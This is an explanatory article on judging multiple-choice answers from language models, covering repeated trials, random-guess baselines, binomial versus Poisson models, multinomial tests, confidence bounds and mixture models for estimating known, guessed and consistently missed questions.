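# Telling knowledge from guessing in language-model answers: repeated trials and random-guess baselines

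## What repeated answers to one question can show

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Much of what researchers know about these models' abilities comes from multiple-choice tests, which a script can grade. A correct answer may reflect knowledge or luck, and on a question with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question many times and compare the answers with what guessing would produce. This comparison is good at ruling out blind guessing but much less good at establishing that the model knows the answer.

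Take a question with options A to D, where B is correct. A tester asks it ten times, starting afresh each time so that the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Each of these independent runs is a *trial*. Four of the tallies that could come back look like this:

| A | B (correct) | C | D | Share correct | Agreement | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | confident correctness |
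| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% | consistent error |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | confusion between two options |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 30% | confusion close to uniform guessing |

The share correct estimates the model's *success rate* on this question, which is the probability that it answers correctly on one trial. The *modal answer* is the option the model chooses most often, and *agreement* is the share of trials that give that answer, whether or not it is right. The *guessing baseline* is the distribution of answers expected from a model with no information about the question, which in the simplest case is 25% for each letter.

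A model that answers a question correctly in all ten trials shows *confident correctness*, meaning that it gives the right answer far more often than expected from guessing. Guessing uniformly among four options would produce ten correct answers about once in a million attempts. A model that chooses C, a wrong answer, in all ten trials shows a *consistent error*, meaning that it gives the same wrong answer on all or nearly all trials. Agreement is 100% in both cases, so a tester could not tell them apart without the answer key.

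*Confusion* covers answers that vary between trials because no option dominates. The 5–5 tally is an example, but it is far from ignorance. The model never chose A or D, and a uniform guesser would rarely avoid two options for ten trials, so something has ruled those two out. The last tally looks like *uniform guessing*, the extreme case of confusion, but ten trials are too few to distinguish it reliably from an uneven preference. A uniform guesser produces exactly 3–3–2–2 only about 1.4 times as often as a model that chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

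A single run gives only one letter per question. If the four kinds of question were equally common in a test and the tallies matched the true rates, only 56% of right answers on one run would come from confidently correct questions. Another 28% would come from 5–5 questions, and 17% from near-uniform guessing. Of the wrong answers, 45% would be consistent errors.

An average over many runs doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, runs most models through some tests 16 times and reports the mean. A mean of 50% could come from a model that always gets the same half of the questions right or from one that wavers between two options on every question, and only a tally for each question can distinguish the two.

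Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, sorted such tallies into a simple grid. They asked each question ten times and labelled it SURE if nine or ten answers were identical and UNSURE otherwise, then split both groups into right and wrong. They note that "being SURE does not mean being correct". They used a generous rule for the UNSURE group, counting a question as right if the correct option was among the most frequent answers, including ties. Both the 5–5 and 3–3–2–2 tallies above would count as "unsure and right", so a majority verdict can reveal little about how the answers were spread.

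### Why the answers vary

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then makes a weighted random draw. The *temperature*, T, controls how much randomness enters that draw. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and its probabilities at temperature 1 are 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives roughly 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so all ten out of ten trials give A. If the correct answer is B, confusion would then look like a consistent error.

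Trials at temperature zero can therefore show which option leads, but hardly by how much. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, relays a related complaint from Miller, who writes on the statistics of evaluation. Lowering the temperature may only move variance from individual trials, where repetition averages it out, to differences between questions, which repetition does not reduce. In the true/false example that *GYROval* cites, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. These values result when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and temperature zero pushes each one to 0 or 1.

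Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for reasons that have little to do with the question. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this variation to arithmetic. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum, and fast inference software chooses the order according to how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a last-digit difference can change which one scores higher. *GYROval* reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero. When the lab used software that made the calculation independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 completions were identical. Different completions can still end in the same answer letter, so 80 texts need not mean much disagreement about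 the answer. This variation indicates a near-tie between tokens somewhere in the text, but it can't replace sampling from the model's distribution of answers.

When a model reasons at length before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the final letter depends on that reasoning. The model may therefore reach different letters on different trials, even if it is almost certain of its letter once the reasoning is written. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that an early divergence can compound over a long chain of thought, and that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

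Evaluators have not settled on one temperature setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 in four widely used testing libraries. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses 0 for models without a reasoning mode and 0.6 for those with one, unless the developer recommends something else. Agreement of 90% means something different at each of these settings, so a tally of repeated answers should be reported with its temperature.

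### From text to tally

Each trial returns text, and a script has to find the answer in it. Artificial Analysis instructs the model to end with a line like "Answer: A" and searches for that pattern. If the search fails, the script tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. It keeps the last match, because models sometimes correct their answers midway. Pinhanez and colleagues asked for the letter on the first line and in most runs cut the output off after three tokens, so their trials measure answers given without written reasoning.

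These choices can change a score by more than guessing does. On one four-option test, Epoch AI recorded mean accuracies of 15% for two older open models and 13% for a third, all well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scores were this low because the models often failed to put the answer in the required format, and the script gave those replies no points. A tally of repeated trials can avoid this problem with a fifth column for unreadable replies. Without one, a model that correctly picks B every time but formats half its replies badly would show a success rate of 50% and seem unsure of the answer.

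The tester must also decide whether to count the letters a model chooses or the content of those options. Many models have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose or avoid an option because of its letter or place in the list. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a pull towards early options such as A or late ones such as E. If the options stay in a fixed order, a model that always picks the third one will answer C in all ten of ten trials. To guard against this, the tester can use *option shuffling*, which means presenting the same options in a new order on each trial and scoring the content chosen rather than the letter. The same model's answers would then be spread across the content of all four options, and the tally would look like uniform guessing.

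### Agreement as a sign of correctness

In this field, "confidence" can mean how often an answer recurs over repeated trials, as in the term "confident correctness", or what the model writes about its own certainty. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, requires a written confidence score between 0% and 100% next to each answer. The two kinds of confidence don't have to match, since a model could choose C on ten trials out of ten and write 60% each time. The written score is also sampled text, so it can change from one trial to the next.

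The idea that behavioural confidence signals correctness comes largely from a method for raising test scores. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 such answers to each question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with a single temperature-zero answer to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They proposed using this share to estimate uncertainty, with low agreement suggesting that the model does not know the answer.

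Their explanation was that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. That is plausible for arithmetic, where two faulty calculations seldom produce the same wrong number. It is less plausible for multiple choice, where a question with four options has only three wrong answers and test writers try to make at least one of them attractive. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong option the other 60%, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* set out to test whether reasoning models' errors are too repeatable for a vote to correct, by sampling five answers per question and counting how often all five agreed.

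Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists reasons a model may repeat a wrong answer, including a memorised rule of thumb, a shared misconception and a preference for a position in the list of options. Ding also points out that the minimum possible agreement depends on the test. With four options, agreement cannot fall below about a quarter even if the model answers at random, and in ten trials the minimum is 30%, since one option must collect at least three answers. Agreement of 40% is therefore weak evidence on a four-option question, but it would be striking on a competition problem with a thousand possible answers.

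Real models produce the second tally in the table. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine three-option reading questions without the passage they were about. Bradley shuffled the options and ran each question 1,200 times, so uniform guessing would have put about 400 answers on each option. On three of the nine questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Position is an unlikely cause because the options were shuffled.

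### A test whose scores have aged

Many experiments on repeated answers use GPQA Diamond, the most selective part of a larger collection called GPQA. It has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, expert validators answered each question correctly, and at most one of three non-experts did. The questions are meant to be "Google-proof", so that searching the web helps little. Because there are only 198 questions, each one changes the score by about half a percentage point. Epoch AI saw average scores for one open model, gpt-oss, range from 74% to 80% under different prompts and temperatures, and could not distinguish those differences from noise.

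In September–October 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard was 96.3%, or about seven misses in 198, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, but its archived results include 50% for the GPT-4o of May 2024 and 65% for GPT-4.1, the model family behind most of Ding's data. Error rates from such experiments are therefore out of date, though the reasoning about what a tally can prove still applies to newer models.

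A tally far from the guessing baseline is evidence that the model isn't guessing uniformly, but it does not by itself show knowledge. Ten answers of B and ten answers of C are equally improbable under uniform guessing, so a test would reject guessing just as firmly in both cases. The answer key shows that B is correct, but not why the model chose it. If the options were in the same order every time, a model that always picks the second option would also answer B all ten times.

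## What pure guessing would look like: the binomial and Poisson models

A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time in the long run, but its score over ten trials can vary considerably. Two or three correct answers are typical, none is fairly common, and six is possible. Before treating a tally as a sign of knowledge, a tester needs to know how often luck alone would produce it. The binomial distribution gives that probability for a fixed number of trials. The Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of rare events, gives the wrong probabilities for trials on a single question but works well for one particular count across a whole test.

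### Ten guesses at one question

Take a guesser that picks each of four options with probability 1/4. One way to get exactly two correct answers in ten trials is to be right on the first two and wrong on the other eight. The probability of that sequence is (1/4)² × (3/4)⁸, or about 0.63%. There are 45 ways to choose which two of the ten trials are correct, and all are equally likely, so the total is 45 × 0.63%, or about 28%. For n trials with success rate p, the same argument gives the probability of exactly k correct answers:

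P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The mean of this distribution is np, which is 2.5 here, and its variance is np(1 − p), or 1.875. The table shows the distribution for ten trials. The third column gives the number of questions expected at each count for a guesser, which is the probability multiplied by 198, the number of questions in GPQA Diamond. The last column shows an invented model for comparison.

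| Correct out of 10 | Probability when guessing | Expected questions out of 198 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 11.2 | 40 |
| 1 | 18.8% | 37.2 | 15 |
| 2 | 28.2% | 55.8 | 12 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 49.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 28.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.6 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.31% | 0.6 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.039% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.006 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0002 | 55 |

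A guesser gets six or more right on 2.0% of questions and eight or more on 0.04%. More options make high counts rarer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to five-option questions, where the chance of six or more correct falls to 0.6%.

The formula also covers a single run through a whole test, where n is the number of questions instead of trials. A guesser who answers 198 four-option questions scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a score of 30% on one run is unremarkable.

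### Reading the histogram

The expected column is a histogram of pure guessing, and a real model's results can depart from it in three places.

A model that only guessed would be expected to answer about 3.9 questions correctly six or more times, and almost none eight or more times. The invented model has 100 questions at six or more and 81 at eight or more. Even if it had guessed on every question, luck would explain only about four of the 100. The rest could reflect knowledge or a habit that happens to match the answer key.

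A guesser should score zero on about 11 questions, but the invented model does so on 40. The excess means something steers the model away from the correct option on many questions. It may repeat one wrong answer or switch between two. Both score 0 out of 10, so the tester has to look at which options the model chose. A single question with no correct answers is weak evidence of either, since a guesser produces one about once in 18 questions, and it is weaker still with fewer trials. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, asked each question five times and described Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "decisive" because it was usually right every time or wrong every time. On a four-option question, a guesser is wrong all five times in 24% of cases, so only the all-correct results are hard to get by luck.

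In the middle range, a guesser should get five, six or seven correct answers on about 15 questions, but the invented model does so on 31. Wavering between the right answer and one wrong answer would produce such an excess. The boundaries of this range are not sharp, however, because a question with a true success rate of 50% will get eight or more correct answers 5% of the time and two or fewer equally often.

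The histogram also limits how much of the test the model could have guessed. A pure guesser would have 56 questions with exactly two correct answers, but the invented model has only 12, so uniform guessing can hardly account for much more than a fifth of the test. A proper estimate requires fitting a mixture of several kinds of question.

The variance of the counts shows differences that an average score hides. A model that always answers the same 50 of the 198 questions correctly and always misses the rest averages about 25%, as a guesser would. But the variance of its counts across questions is about 19, about ten times the 1.875 that guessing produces.

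The histogram provides less evidence about guessing when the best models have nearly solved a test. The Vals AI leaderboard of 1 September 2026 ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on GPQA Diamond with 95.45%, or 189 correct answers out of 198. If that model knew 186 answers and guessed on the other 12 questions, it would get nine wrong on average. Only about a dozen questions would then provide evidence about guessing, and the expected number of them with six or more correct answers is 0.24.

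### Where the Poisson model fits

The Poisson distribution describes how many times an event happens when there are very many opportunities for it and each has a very small chance. Its only parameter is the mean, λ, and the probability of k events is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

Setting λ to 2.5, the average number of correct guesses in ten trials, gives the Poisson model the same average as the binomial but a different distribution.

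| | Binomial, 10 trials at 1/4 | Poisson, mean 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 0 correct | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| 6 or more correct | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 8 or more correct | 0.042% | 0.42% |
| 11 or more correct | impossible | 0.006% |

The Poisson model has no upper limit, so it gives a tiny probability to impossible results such as eleven correct answers in ten trials. More seriously, it makes eight or more correct answers ten times too likely. Over 198 questions, it predicts an average of 0.84 questions with at least eight correct answers and a 57% chance of at least one such question. The true figures for a guesser are 0.08 and 8%. A tester using the Poisson baseline would therefore dismiss a question with eight correct answers as luck.

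The Poisson variance exceeds the binomial variance by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 4/3 for four options however many trials are run. The two models get closer only as p, the chance of a correct guess on each trial, gets smaller. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test format that lowers p by pooling the options of several questions into one list. Five four-option questions then share 20 options, and the chance of guessing any one question correctly falls from 1/4 to 1/20. In ten trials at 1/20, the chance of three or more correct guesses is 1.2% under the binomial model and 1.4% under the Poisson model, which is close enough for most purposes.

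The Poisson model does fit the number of *questions* on which a guesser reaches some rare result. In a 198-question test, a guesser has a 0.04% chance of getting eight or more correct answers on any given question, so the expected number of such questions is 198 × 0.000416, or about 0.08. The Poisson formula then gives a 7.9% chance of at least one such question and a 0.3% chance of two or more. The exact calculation gives the same rounded figures. One such question is therefore mildly surprising from a guesser, and two are strong evidence against guessing throughout the test. The approximation is close even for six or more correct answers, where the mean is 3.9. The chance of nine or more such questions is 1.9% by the Poisson formula and 1.8% exactly.

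Researchers who study repeated answers seem to use binomial or multinomial baselines, and Poisson baselines are hard to find. The nearest example is *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which counts the correctly formed words in each window of a model's output and compares the counts with a Poisson distribution at successive points in training. It uses the index of dispersion, the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution. Early in training, correct words are scarce and the counts are close to Poisson. Later the index falls below 1, which the paper interprets as a shift from scattered successes to regular usage.

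The Poisson baseline is reasonable when correct words are rare, but less so as they become common. If a window holds about 100 words and each is correct independently with probability 80%, the mean is 80, the variance is 16 and the index is 0.2. Part of the fall in the index could therefore come from the limited number of words each window can hold, with no change in how regularly correct words occur. The same problem arises when the index is applied to repeated answers. Uniform guessing among four options gives an index of 0.75, so a Poisson baseline would make pure guessing look more regular than chance.

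### Agreement on any option

The calculations so far have counted only correct answers, but a guesser's answers can agree on any of the four options. If the threshold for agreement is more than half the trials, two options cannot both reach it, so the chance of agreement is the sum of the four options' probabilities, which is four times the tail probability for a single option.

A guesser therefore gives the same answer six or more times out of ten on 7.9% of questions, or about 16 out of 198. It gives the same answer eight or more times on 0.17% of questions, or about one question in every three 198-question tests. All ten answers match on about four questions in a million.

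At lower thresholds, multiplying by four counts some tallies more than once. For five or more identical answers it gives 31.3% instead of the correct 31.1%, because a 5–5 tally is counted under both options. For three or more it gives 190% instead of 100%, because with four options and ten trials, at least one option must appear three times. A guesser's most common level of agreement is 40%, and its average is 42%, so comparing a model's average agreement over ten trials with 25% would make a pure guesser appear to have preferences.

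*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses all four counts at once in an exact multinomial test, which extends the binomial test to more than two outcomes. The test adds up the probabilities of all tallies that are no more likely under uniform guessing than the one observed. If a model chooses the correct option five times and one wrong option five times, a binomial test on the number of correct answers gives a p-value of 7.8%, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The multinomial test gives a p-value of 0.7%, because a guesser would also rarely leave two options unchosen.

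With ten trials, even this test misses many departures from uniform guessing. A 6–3–1–0 tally is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.037), but 5–4–1–0 is not (p = 0.080). *KScope* labels a question "absent knowledge" when the test fails to reject uniform guessing. That label is safe only with many samples, because with few the test may fail to reject even when the model is not guessing uniformly. Xiao and colleagues used 100 responses per question, spread over 20 rewordings, after finding in a trial on one dataset and one model that the labels stopped changing much at that point. The rewordings reduce the influence of any single phrasing, but if different wordings favour different answers, responses to the same wording will resemble one another more than the test assumes.

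### Testing many questions at once

A 5% significance level allows a false alarm on one guessed question in twenty, or up to ten when the test is applied separately to 198 guessed questions. The actual number is lower because the counts are whole numbers. Requiring six or more correct answers gives the 3.9 false alarms in the histogram, and the multinomial test at 5% gives about seven.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 198 questions, a result on any one question counts as significant only if its probability under guessing is at most 0.05/198, or 0.025%. Getting at least eight of ten correct has a probability of 0.042% and fails, but getting nine correct passes. At least nine identical answers, whichever option they agree on, have a probability of 0.012% and also pass. This gives some support to Pinhanez and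 colleagues' rule for labeling a question SURE. On all 1,273 five-option questions of MedQA, the medical exam in their study, a uniform guesser would produce only 0.03 SURE questions on average, so a SURE label is enough to reject uniform guessing even after a search through the whole test.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than many studies need. To describe a group of questions, a tester can compare the number of questions that reach a threshold with the number expected from guessing, as in the histogram. The invented model has 81 questions with eight or more correct answers, while guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one.

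Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that researchers often try many prompts on one set of questions and report the best score. The fair comparison is with the best score from an equal number of random guessers. If F is the probability that one guesser scores below some threshold, the probability that the best of t independent guessers reaches it is 1 − F^t. For 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average, compared with 50% for a single guesser.

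Yauney and Mimno then tested six models of about seven billion parameters with up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks. Of 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 did not beat the score expected from the best of the random guessers. The same thing can happen with repeated trials. If a tester tries 20 prompts on one four-option question, runs each ten times and keeps the best, a pure guesser will get six or more of the ten right about a third of the time.

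### Questions with different numbers of options

Many tests mix question types, and their chance score is usually the average of 1/(number of options) across all questions. This average is 25.04% for the 3,842 questions in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) and 28% for the multiple-choice part of the university exam that Gabay and colleagues used.

That average gives the correct mean score, but calculating the spread requires the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes when each trial has its own probability. Despite its name, this distribution generalises the binomial and is distinct from the Poisson formula above. Its mean is the sum of the individual probabilities p_i, and its variance is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). Yauney and Mimno use it for a logic task whose questions have between two and five options.

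Someone guessing on four questions with two, three, four and five options has a 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 chance, or 0.83%, of getting all four right. The average chance per question is 32%, and a binomial model using that average gives 1.06%. For a single run, the binomial result is usually this close to the exact one.

When questions are asked repeatedly, using their average chance of a correct guess can badly underestimate how many a guesser will get right on most trials, because a few easy-to-guess questions account for most of them. Suppose a test has 20 true/false questions and 178 four-option questions, each asked ten times. A guesser has a 5.5% chance of getting any given true/false question right at least eight times. Across the whole test, about 1.2 questions should reach that score by luck, nearly all of them true/false. Using the average chance of 27.5% for every question would predict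 only 0.17. Calculating each question's probability of reaching the score from its own number of options, then adding these probabilities, gives the correct expected number.

A similar problem affects majority scoring. Gabay and colleagues also counted a question as correct if at least three of five answers were right, and their chart shows the 28% chance line beside both this score and the ordinary average. If 88% of the questions had four options and 12% had two, guessing would average 28% correct answers but produce a correct majority on only 15% of questions. The larger models' majority scores, 58% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.5, are therefore further above chance than they appear in the chart.

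### What ten trials can establish

Ruling out a success rate of 25% is easier than showing that the rate is high. A confidence bound is the standard way to express which rates the data allow. For ten correct answers out of ten, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate r at which a perfect result would happen 5% of the time. Solving r¹⁰ = 0.05 gives r = 0.74. At this confidence level, ten correct answers don't rule out a model that would miss the question on a quarter of future trials.

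This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. It falls to 0.61 for nine correct answers out of ten, 0.49 for eight and 0.30 for six. For five it is 0.22, which no longer excludes guessing.

Cavalin and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same data. They calculate a "minimum success guessing rate", the success rate a model needs to reach a given count practically every time. For ten out of ten, this rate is 0.9999, and they conclude that a model can pass by guessing only if its success rate is above that. Pinhanez and colleagues use the same reasoning to equate nine identical answers out of ten with a success rate of 0.99.

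The calculation gives the success rate a model needs to pass almost every time, but a tester needs to know how low the success rate could be for a model that has passed once. A model with a success rate of 80% gets nine or more answers right in 38% of ten-trial experiments. Supporting a lower bound of 0.99 on the success rate would take 299 correct answers in a row, and even a bound of 0.90 would take 29. The nine-out-of-ten rule is a sound screen against uniform guessing, but its "0.99" is not a measured success rate.

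Bayesian methods give slightly different numbers. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* proposes starting with a prior distribution over the success rate and updating it with the results. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, ten correct answers out of ten give a 95% probability that the rate is above 0.76. The method can also treat refusals and badly formatted replies as separate outcomes, which suits tallies with a column for unreadable answers. With either method, the bound applies to a question the tester chose in advance. If the model had a 70% success rate on every question in a 198-question test, it would still get perfect scores on five or six of them, and picking those out afterwards would make it look more reliable than it is.

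The same reasoning gives an upper bound when a model never succeeds. No correct answers in ten trials gives an upper bound of 0.26, which doesn't quite exclude uniform guessing. Excluding it at the 95% level takes 11 failures in a row. The bound becomes useful with many more trials. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, a researcher drew ten hard mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed in all of its earlier runs and ran the model 100 more times on each. No run succeeded. Because the researcher chose these problems for their earlier failures, only the new runs count as fresh evidence, and they put an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate for each problem.

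The number of trials a tester needs depends on the success rate that has to be distinguished from guessing. A rate of 40% is a useful example because a model with that rate has some relevant information but is still wrong more often than right. The table gives the lowest number of correct answers that a guesser reaches less than 5% of the time, and the chance that a model with a 40% success rate reaches that number.

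| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance for a guesser | Chance for a 40% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 20 | 9 | 4.1% | 40% |
| 62 | 22 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 100 | 33 | 4.5% | 94% |

With ten trials, the test misses the 40% model five times out of six. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 62 trials, or roughly 175 if the tester also applies the Bonferroni correction for 198 questions. The 100 responses in *KScope* are therefore about the right order of magnitude for finding weak preferences on one question, while ten are enough only for strong ones.

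Larger differences need fewer trials. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) bounds the chance that a guesser is right on at least half of k input lengths, given at most a 1/4 chance of an exact answer at each. The bound is e^(−kD), where D = 0.1438 measures the distance between rates of 1/2 and 1/4. It falls below one in a thousand at 49 lengths and one in a million at 97. This kind of formula is convenient for large k but loose for small k. At ten lengths it gives 24%, while the exact probability is 7.8%.

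### What the model assumes

All of these figures rest on independent trials, uniform guesses and a correct answer key.

Sampling software can make trials dependent. It uses a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed. If all ten trials of a question use the same seed, the program will normally return the same answer ten times, and this agreement is not evidence that the model knows the answer. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied a subtler case, in which each pass through the test has a new seed but all questions within a pass share it.

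Ali tested for groups of questions that a model got right or wrong on the same passes. The test found no such groups in 12 experiments where every answer had its own seed, with 30 to 100 passes each. It found them in all three experiments where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. The negative result supports treating separately seeded answers as independent, although the models were small and the test would often have missed a link between only nine questions.

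A shared seed does not change each question's binomial distribution, but it can badly distort the histogram. In the extreme case, a uniform guesser that replies with a single letter would give the same letter to every question in a pass. After ten passes, all questions with the same correct letter would then have the same count. The expected number of questions with eight or more correct answers would still be 0.08, but the Poisson model for that number would no longer apply, because in the rare event that one question reached eight, about 50 would reach it together.

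Uniform guessing is the weakest of the three assumptions. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, found that models scoring at chance level mostly favoured one letter, and Ali estimates that the small model Llama-3.2-1B puts 90% of its guesses on A. If a model guessed that way on all 198 questions, with the options in a fixed order and the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, it would score eight or more out of ten on about 46 questions and zero on about 106. Its average would still be 25%, but the histogram would look like a mixture of knowledge and consistent error.

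Shuffling the options fixes this failure, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for the content of some options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) questions whether random guessing is a suitable baseline at all, citing evidence that models beat it when they see the options without the question.

Errors in the answer key don't change the guessing baseline, because a uniform guesser matches any fixed letter a quarter of the time. But a wrong key moves a question the model knows from ten out of ten to zero. LabIndex, a site that compiles information about benchmarks, reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid, which would be around 16 questions. Not all of these would have wrong keys, since some may be ambiguous or have no correct option. Still, 16 is more than the 11 questions that pure guessing would leave at zero,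 so if more than 11 questions score zero, the questions should be checked before the result is blamed on the model.

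## Statistical models that estimate how many questions are known, guessed or consistently missed

The random-guess baseline shows which results luck cannot explain. Estimating how many questions a language model knows, guesses or consistently misses also requires an assumption about what kinds of question the test contains. The methods below range from a one-line formula for a single score to statistical models fitted to the answers of nearly 200 language models.

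### The classical correction for guessing

The oldest method assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly. If K is the share of four-option questions the test-taker knows, the expected accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)/4. Solving for K gives

K = (a − 1/4) / (3/4).

An accuracy of 55% on a four-option test therefore gives an estimate of 40% of questions known. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the version examiners use, which subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of options. With four options, the test-taker loses a third of a point for each wrong answer, because a blind guesser gets one question right for every three wrong on average.

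Testing specialists have long doubted the assumption. Lord (1974) called it "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, and Frary considers the word "correction" a misnomer. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives five right answers and ten wrong ones on average, so the formula credits the examinee with 1⅔ questions.

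Partial knowledge makes the estimate too high, while consistent errors make it too low. Suppose a model knows 50 of 100 four-option questions, consistently misses 30 and guesses on 20, getting 5 of those right. Its score is 55, and the formula gives an estimate of 40 known. The estimate is ten too low because the formula treats the 30 consistent errors as unlucky guesses and subtracts one right answer for every three of them.

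A model with a 55% chance of answering each question correctly would average 55% accuracy and be estimated to know 40% of the answers, although it neither knows nor blindly guesses any of them. Ten trials per question easily distinguish this model from one that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest.

| Correct out of 10 | 50 known, 30 missed, 20 guessed | 55% success rate on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
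| 0 | 31.1 questions | 0.03 |
| 1–4 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| 5–9 | 1.6 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 0.3 |

The three groups are easy to identify from the middle column. The 50 questions with ten correct answers are the known group, and the 19 or so with one to nine look like guesses. Out of 20 guessed questions, about one should have no correct answers by chance, so about 30 of the 31 questions with none must be consistent misses.

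The formula doesn't change the ranking of models that answer every question, because it applies the same linear rescaling to every score. It matters more when test-takers can leave questions blank, because a blind guess then scores no better on average than a blank. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend this kind of negative marking for language models in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*. It is rare in human exams partly because it makes people anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't consider that a problem for models.

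### Fitting groups to the histogram

Real histograms are messier than this example, since a model may slip occasionally on questions it knows. A *mixture of binomials* allows for this. It assumes that each question belongs to one of several groups, and that all questions in group g have the same success rate p_g. If w_g is the share of questions in that group, the probability of k correct answers in n trials is

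P(k) = Σ_g w_g × Bin(k; n, p_g),

where Bin is the binomial probability from the previous section. Multiplying P(k) over all questions gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of counts for given values of w_g and p_g. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the likelihood as large as possible.

The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at those values and repeats two steps. It first calculates the probability that each question belongs to each group by dividing that group's term in the sum by the whole sum. It then sets each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities, and its success rate to the average fraction of correct answers, weighting each question by its probability of belonging to the group. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only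 locally best, so testers usually run it from several starting points.

The table shows the first step for a model that consistently misses 30% of questions (3% success rate), guesses on 20% (25% success rate) and knows 50% (95% success rate).

| Correct out of 10 | Missed | Guessed | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
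| 7 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

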